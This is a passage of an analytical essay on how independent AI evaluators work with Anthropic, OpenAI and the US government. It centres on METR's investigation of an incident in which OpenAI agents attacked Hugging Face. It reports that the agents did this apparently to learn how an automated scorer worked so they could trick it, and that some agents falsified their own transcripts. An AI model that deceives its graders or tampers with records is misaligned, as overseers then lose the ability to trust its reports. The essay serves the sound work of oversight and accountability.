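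During its second visit, METR found a way to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. Every message on the board must have had an author, so if a message's author did not appear in the transcripts, a transcript was missing. METR drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. It found only three. Because the sample was so small, the true share that could be found in the transcripts might have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even at 48%, more than half of the relevant activity was missing.

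METR described this limitation in its draft of 7 August. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. This time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts, and 93 of those to the exact action that wrote the message. Some transcripts were missing short stretches, so METR estimated it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

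The investigators learned only on their last visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the two days originally planned would have omitted this, and its readers would have had no reason to suspect it.

An evaluator can detect a gap in the records only if it knows what a complete set looks like. If a shop gives an auditor 285 receipts with serial numbers running up to 1,300, the auditor can see that most are missing. Without the serial numbers, the 285 receipts may look like a full set. In the OpenAI investigation, the message board provided this kind of check on whether the records were complete.

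The board was an imperfect check because an agent could have taken part in the attack without using it. OpenAI had selected most of the final transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so that search would have missed such an agent too. The copy of the board also came from OpenAI, which made it on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control of the system that they could feasibly have deleted messages. METR saw no successful deletions but could not rule them out.

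There is no evidence that OpenAI held back transcripts on purpose. It was still conducting its own investigation of the incident, and it confirmed METR's finding with a larger sample. But most evaluators have nothing like the message board, so if a developer gives them ten internal test results, they can't tell whether it ran twelve tests. A developer could solve this by automatically logging every test when it starts and giving evaluators the whole log, much as a clinical trial registry lists studies that never produced a result.

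### What OpenAI removed, and what METR rewrote

OpenAI received six drafts of METR's report between 1 and 21 August and responded with four rounds of comments. It could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The company told Reuters that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

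METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the gaps marked in the text. Importance was one of the four criteria METR had used to judge Anthropic's redactions. Most of the marked gaps concern intellectual property. The removed details include how OpenAI trained and used the internal model behind most of the attack, some quantities, and parts of METR's method for estimating when events happened. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name.

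The most serious restriction limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages word for word, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR left out one passage because it was not among the thirty and METR was too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. Readers most need the original words when a passage is ambiguous, so the limit removed evidence where METR's own interpretation was weak.

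OpenAI's feedback wasn't limited to confidential information. In response, METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes probably made the report more accurate, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than METR did. But a change of emphasis can affect what readers remember even if no facts are removed. METR's statement about redactions doesn't cover such changes, and the earlier drafts are private.

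METR admits in a footnote that its investigators also knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. METR had explained similar choices in its May report on four companies by its need for good relations with those companies. Here it was also worried about future invitations from any developer. That is a respectable reason for tact, but readers can't tell which passages it softened. They can reasonably rely on the report's facts and assume that its criticism of OpenAI is, if anything, mild.

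### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the same day. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and could take their findings into account, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report, so it could not respond to OpenAI's claims before publication.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their test. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

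METR supports its account with quotations from the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI quotes no reasoning from the attack. Each account may be true of some agents, since about 700 took part and METR found a variety of reasons. METR's account is better supported, but METR chose the quotations, and readers can't search the transcripts for counterexamples.

A second difference concerns the agents' tampering with records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had successfully faked the record of a command. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI may have been referring to a separate log that the agents could not alter, but METR thought any model checking the agents' work would probably have used transcripts like those METR received.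 Readers can't tell whether the two statements conflict until OpenAI specifies which logs it meant.

OpenAI describes the weeks before the attack in detail, while METR discusses them briefly and only from 26 June. In late June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several of these signals. OpenAI's account of these failures is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company.

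OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's terms excluded any assessment of safeguards, though METR thought the usual filters on hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini pointed out, and METR's report only summarises them. Testing the main model with different instructions could have shown whether the wording contributed to the attack, but OpenAI had cut off access to the model and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

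### Cotra's argument for publishing evidence

In September, Cotra wrote about this kind of work in general, in a personal essay that she said did not represent her employer's views. She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI, because most of their claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible along with their conclusions.

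She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from one another. They find it hard to share details privately with competitors, for social and legal reasons. Their researchers read each other's public reports instead, but these seldom contain enough detail to copy a safety practice. Second, scientists outside the companies could join the discussion about safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from faster development. Third, the public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

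Cotra has a stake in this argument because METR already works in roughly this way. But the proposal is not simply self-serving, because the third benefit would also expose METR's mistakes.

The Hugging Face investigation gives a small example of how published evidence lets outsiders question a test's scores. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. METR cites an estimate by the test's developers that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended route. If that proportion holds for the tasks, at least 269 are impossible. Models would then have produced "correct" answers to at least 71 impossible tasks, presumably by cheating, and scores on the test would overstate their ability. Alternatively, the estimate may be too high. Readers could not have noticed this discrepancy if METR and OpenAI had published only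 their conclusions.

Cotra admits that METR fell short of her ideal because it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. The prompts matter because the investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR disclosed that the agents analysing the text made errors, including overlooking a large amount of data, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

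Their instructions could also change a result considerably. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, gave a figure of around 50%. METR deserves credit for publishing both figures, but outsiders can't judge which criteria were better without seeing the prompts.

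Cotra therefore goes too far when she writes that a careful reader's interpretation is "about as good as mine". She had seen many more transcripts and had questioned OpenAI's researchers. Readers of METR's report are in a much better position than readers who are given only a conclusion, but they still depend on which evidence the investigators chose to publish.

### Trade secrets and misuse

Developers can object to Cotra's first benefit because a rival that learns enough to copy a safety practice may also learn how to build a better product. The objection is weak for monitoring, because learning how OpenAI watches its agents for misbehaviour would help a competitor supervise its own agents but do little to make its models more capable.

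The objection is much stronger for training. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are valuable qualities in a product. It also believes that this training reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the attack. A full account of the training would therefore help rivals as well as safety researchers. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the method private, but it could still describe the behaviour the training rewarded, and to some extent it did.

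OpenAI's limit on quotations is harder to defend. Rivals can train models on another model's reasoning, but this would normally take far more text than seventy additional short passages. If a few passages contained real secrets, OpenAI could have removed them and allowed the rest.

The risk of misuse does not explain why OpenAI published a detailed account of how the agents broke in but left out its instructions to them. Forlini noted that Hugging Face's own report, from July, even included lines of code. OpenAI had also told the maker of the affected software about its weaknesses so that they could be fixed, after which the details would be less useful to attackers. Publication still carries some risk, since other companies may be slow to install the fixes, and future models may learn from the reports how agents falsified their records.

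### Checking claims in private

Another way to protect trade secrets is to let evaluators examine everything privately and publish only whether the developer's claims are true. The Hugging Face investigation supports part of this approach. Outsiders could not have discovered the missing transcripts from published material, because the check required the complete message board and hundreds of very long transcripts. The check also had a definite answer, since an agent's transcript was either in the set or not.

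The public would have learned little about the agents' motives from a private verdict. An evaluator might have confirmed that OpenAI's account was "broadly accurate", since the agents were cheating on a test, but the public would not have learned that the investigators thought the agents were mainly targeting the scorer.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, which is precise enough for an evaluator to check privately. The evaluator could run the monitoring system on the saved transcripts, note the time of the first alert, and publish the result without revealing how the system works. The evaluator would also need to ask whether OpenAI had adjusted the system after reading those transcripts. If so, the early alert would be weak evidence that the system could catch a different attack.

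## Publication rights of evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

While METR and Redwood were investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also let them privately test the system that monitors its agents. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group worked inside the company, looking for ways to get past the monitoring. They found several and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

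The two researchers were embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices or systems. They learn much more than testers who question a model from outside, so what they publish could harm the developer more. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with several evaluators over who would control their reports.

### From informal pilots to public promises

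METR did its early tests for developers under non-disclosure agreements, when it was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It also had limited access to the models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning that ARC would need to test the final version of GPT-4, and do some extra training itself, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

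OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as open-ended, with each group using its own methods and reaching its own assessment. But the groups may not be free to publish their results. AI companies have contracts with some evaluators that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Reuters has seen one such contract. If "confidential" covers everything that isn't public, it includes any test result for an unreleased model.

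In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, both companies promised evaluators more freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". It proposed that companies and evaluators agree on scope and access before testing. Evaluators would control their own findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Both promises left room for redactions. Amodei's covered key findings but not necessarily the evidence for them, and OpenAI's expressly allowed companies to protect sensitive information.

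Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

In October, Reuters reported that the companies had been asking for much more control in private than they had promised in public. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

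Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Both replies are consistent with at least part of Reuters' account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and OpenAI could control much of a report through redactions without approving the full text. But Reuters' sources were anonymous and were describing a negotiation, in which each side often asks for more than it expects to get.

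### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that were more generous than its reported position ten days earlier. According to Reuters, the company is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
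- Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and nearly the access of an employee.

METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

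Amodei's promise therefore holds for METR but not yet for SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier. Anthropic explains that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. This is a fair reason for Anthropic to read a draft and point out mistakes, but a weaker one for a right of approval, which would also let it block a report that had no mistakes. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

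Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right. A bank can't send its examiners away, while Anthropic agreed to METR's presence voluntarily. But METR can tell the public much more than American bank examiners, who generally keep their findings confidential.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French report on the announcement, said in its headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That seems right about METR's conclusions, but two reports that METR published on 5 November made clear that it does not hold for the evidence.

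### METR's reports of 5 November

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review is good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its reviews that spring, METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions, so those reviews are weaker evidence of what the company would tolerate.

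Anthropic's redaction rights look broader than the October announcement suggested. Reuters had reported that Anthropic could require "narrowly defined redactions", and UA.News listed customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture among the categories. But METR states at the top of both November reports that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers, a reason that covers much more than those categories. METR may have done this assessment under separate terms, or the October categories may be broader than they sound. Outsiders can't tell which, but either party could clear this up by publishing the definition of permitted redactions.

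METR used its right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they were meant to protect. This limits any right to dispute redactions in public, because readers cannot judge who is right if METR can only say that "an important piece of evidence" is missing.

METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Readers who can't see the evidence therefore have less reason to rely on METR's interpretation.

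### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

The best-defined assessment is Apollo's. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger also known as thezvi, a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

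- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as training data, test results and records from its monitoring systems.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR had agreed only preliminarily on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

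Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the description fits. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny in the same sense as Apollo's.

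Apollo will publish two reports and list in them the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but hard to enforce. If a finding is both unfavourable and confidential, OpenAI could truthfully cite confidentiality, and readers would not know whether it also wanted to avoid embarrassment.

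A separate rule covers what Apollo hears from OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish it only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true and that Apollo may publish it. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out different terms. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The announcement does not say how early OpenAI receives the report, so readers can't tell how long OpenAI could delay it. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete,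 unredacted findings.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI has kept internal, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction because an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Unless OpenAI releases the model Transluce tests, the public will learn nothing from those tests, even if Transluce finds the same tendencies. The committee will learn what Transluce finds, but it oversees OpenAI from within, and this agreement does not require it to tell anyone else.

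The table compares Anthropic's tiers with the terms that Apollo and Transluce announced.

| Arrangement | Access | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | One narrow investigation | Anthropic | Anything, by refusing approval | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | The evaluator | Passages it redacts | It can challenge redactions in public |
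| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Close to an employee's; Anthropic encourages staff to talk | METR | "Narrowly defined" material as announced; any non-public information in the November reports | It can challenge redactions and say whether findings depend on them |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months; selected records and approved staff | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence; statements by staff that OpenAI won't attest and Apollo can't establish | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
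| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and approved staff | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

### A test rerun until it passed

Suppose a developer reports that its new model passed a test for deception. Over lunch, an employee tells an embedded evaluator that the model failed four times before passing, and that the developer reported only the pass.

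Reruns can make a pass nearly worthless as evidence of safety. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one run, its chance of passing at least once in five independent runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But a software fault may have spoiled the first four runs, which would justify the reruns, and the employee who reported them may not have known about the fault. The evaluator therefore needs to see the run records as well as hear the employee's account.

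Under SecureBio's terms, readers would learn about the reruns only if Anthropic approved the report. If Anthropic asked SecureBio to omit them as a condition of approval, the published report would show no sign that anything was missing.

An evaluator in the middle tier could publish the finding without approval. Anthropic might redact details such as the name of the test, but the evaluator could object publicly. However, the evaluator has less access than METR, so it may be less likely to learn of the finding.

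If Anthropic reran a test until it passed, METR would have the best chance of hearing about it, because Anthropic has told its staff to treat METR much like colleagues. METR could report the reruns under the terms announced in October, since they are a finding about the company's practices. But Anthropic could use the redaction rights in the November reports to remove the number of runs and what the test measured, because neither is public. Readers might then learn only that METR had less confidence in the test than Anthropic did, and that the reasons were confidential.

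Apollo would have more trouble learning what happened. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few people would want to report a colleague's shortcut under that condition. In its October proposal, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

If the employee is on the approved list, Apollo can ask OpenAI for the test records. If the records show five runs, Apollo no longer needs an attestation, though OpenAI can still ask it to remove confidential details. If Apollo can't get the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. Readers will then learn either about the reruns or that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

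A refusal is hard to interpret because OpenAI would refuse to attest to a false story as well as to a true one it considered too confidential. Suppose Apollo hears 100 stories that it can't check, of which 60 are true, and asks OpenAI to attest to each. If OpenAI attests to 30 of the true stories, then 30 of the 70 it refuses, or about 43%, are true. If it attests to 54, only 6 of the 46 it refuses, or about 13%, are true. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and received. OpenAI could help by saying which stories it denies and which it considers too confidential to confirm.

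The attestation rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of a report that people will treat as authoritative. But it also gives OpenAI a say over what gets published that the subject of a newspaper story doesn't have. A journalist who heard the same account from three employees could publish it even if the company objected, but Apollo apparently could not without other evidence.

Transluce might find the reruns without a tip, because it will have many transcripts from past tests. If the failed runs weren't among them, it could ask for the full set and publicly report a refusal by OpenAI. A careful reader would then know which records were missing. But if OpenAI used the model only internally, Transluce couldn't publish anything about its results.

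### Trade secrets that are also evidence of risk

The companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters reported that the talks covered two precautions, letting employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The worry is reasonable, since METR has staff at Anthropic and is also preparing to assess OpenAI's models. Someone who has seen how one company trains its models can't forget it when talking to the other. The ban on working at both would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, because METR could send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, readers would lose comparisons of the two companies by a single group, and each evaluator would depend more on its one host.

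Watching the evaluators has a bigger drawback, because an employee may not mention a problem to them if a colleague is in the room. OpenAI had the two researchers accompanied on site during the monitoring test in July and August. It also gave them devices that never left the premises. These protect secrets without affecting what anyone tells the evaluators.

These precautions limit what evaluators can carry away, but leave open what to do when a trade secret is itself evidence of risk. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture off limits even to METR. Suppose a developer invented an architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in words. The model might be faster and cheaper to run, so competitors would want the design. But staff who check the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions would see less of its reasoning, so the design would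 also be a reason to trust that monitoring less.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has such a design. If a developer had one, an evaluator could report that the model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide than in earlier models, without describing the design. Competitors would still learn from that report that something had changed, so the developer might want to remove the finding. An evaluator who couldn't see the architecture would have to discover the problem through experiments, which takes longer and may fail.

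### Share prices, lawsuits and the choice of evaluator

Reuters noted that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. At a $1 trillion valuation, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $10 billion, so even a small chance that a safety report would cause one gives a company a strong motive to control the report's wording. A listing also creates pressure to disclose, because American law requires public companies to report material risks and investors can sue if they don't. Reuters did not link any particular term in the agreements to a planned listing.

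OpenAI also has a legal reason to be cautious about attestations. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI around the time the company announced the agreements. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An attestation is a formal statement by the company, so an opponent in court could quote it. Lawyers might therefore advise OpenAI to refuse one even on a fairly minor matter, and a refusal would not necessarily indicate a serious problem.

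The companies also choose their own evaluators, and in some cases pay them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But its first embedded evaluator, announced in September, was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

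Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. At the time, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and publish.

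OpenAI's arrangements raise different conflicts. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the cost of computing power and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are legitimate, but a company could also use them to exclude a critic. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may still have a financial reason to stay on good terms with a client that once wanted to buy it.

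METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Whether OpenAI gave "employee-like access"

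In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the November agreements fell well short of this. She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots".

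Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so readers may want to discount its judgments, but the terms it quotes come from OpenAI and Apollo.

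OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking key safety claims.

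The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Anthropic had given METR something close to employee access a month earlier without any standard to follow, so the lack of standards does not explain the shortfall.

OpenAI is right that no agreed standard exists. Charnock and colleagues had found in January that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. But OpenAI could have followed existing proposals. METR had published one in October, and the AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its own conditions.

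More limited access can also be defended, because an evaluator who wants to know whether training rewarded deception needs the training data and the model's transcripts much more than Slack. Apollo is due to receive that kind of evidence for the first stage of its work. Messages between staff matter more for questions about the company's conduct, such as who noticed a warning and what they did about it. They could also matter for Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because an employee might have mentioned an odd episode to a colleague without reporting it as an incident.

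Mowshowitz criticized the terms but welcomed the agreements because the evaluators are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is a clear improvement on the terms of that summer's monitoring test, under which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions.

Transluce's staff will start work at OpenAI in early December, so their six weeks should end around mid-January 2027. They intend to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, but have not settled the details with OpenAI. Because Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, its first report should help readers judge whether OpenAI is moving towards the access Altman promised.

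## Tests and reports that only governments see

Governments also test AI models before release, and some laws entitle them to reports that companies never publish. Governments keep secrets even though they have no product to sell, and outsiders may learn even less about their tests than about tests by evaluators embedded in a company.

### The White House testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

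The second was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early so that they can strengthen important computer systems. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence. It places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release, though press reports often described them as the period before public release.

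Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official replied that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among them. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had largely been left out. Those present could not scan or photograph the document, so even they had to rely on memory.

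Most of what outsiders know of the contents comes from unnamed people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models (which developers don't release for download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would review each model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open models later.

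The White House testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had no duty to release results or name the companies that took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders therefore had a developer's statement that a review had happened, but no government account of what it found.

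### The case for secrecy, and what it leaves uncovered

Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the document is still changing. The national security argument is strong for the tests themselves. A list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would be useful to foreign governments, and a developer could use it to train a model to do badly on those tasks. A Semafor columnist added that the framework's real use may be to give the government a head start on new methods of cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

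The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. This is a reason to protect the files companies hand over, but it does not apply to the rules for reviewing them.

Several critics accepted some secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) conceded that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework. The signatories, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked for its standards, requirements and structure. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested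 a copy under freedom-of-information law.

The second defence is weaker, because AI companies often revise their safety policies and publish each version with a date, and the White House could do the same. The Semafor columnist suspected that officials had little to hide yet because the science of testing is so new. If so, publication would be embarrassing, but it would let outside specialists point out what was missing.

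The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the most important objection: outsiders can't check an approval or a refusal. They may suspect that a model passed because its company has friends in the administration, or failed because it doesn't. The issue had already come up in June, when the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before allowing the models back.

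Much depends on the quality of a review. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A careful review stops 9 of those 10 and wrongly stops 9 of the 90 safe models. A careless review stops only 1 of the 10 dangerous models and the same number of safe ones.

| Review | Models approved | Dangerous among those approved | Models stopped | Dangerous among those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
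| Careful | 82 | 1 (about 1%) | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Careless | 90 | 9 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |

If a review is careful, approval makes it much less likely that the model is dangerous, and refusal makes it much more likely. A careless review leaves that chance at its initial 10%, whatever the reviewers decide. Readers who know nothing about the review can't tell whether it was careful. Officials could help by publishing how the review performed on models whose abilities were already known, which would not require releasing any test questions.

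Participation is voluntary, so some models may never be reviewed. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers could decline, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the time allowed might be too short to find a problem.

### What the British institute publishes

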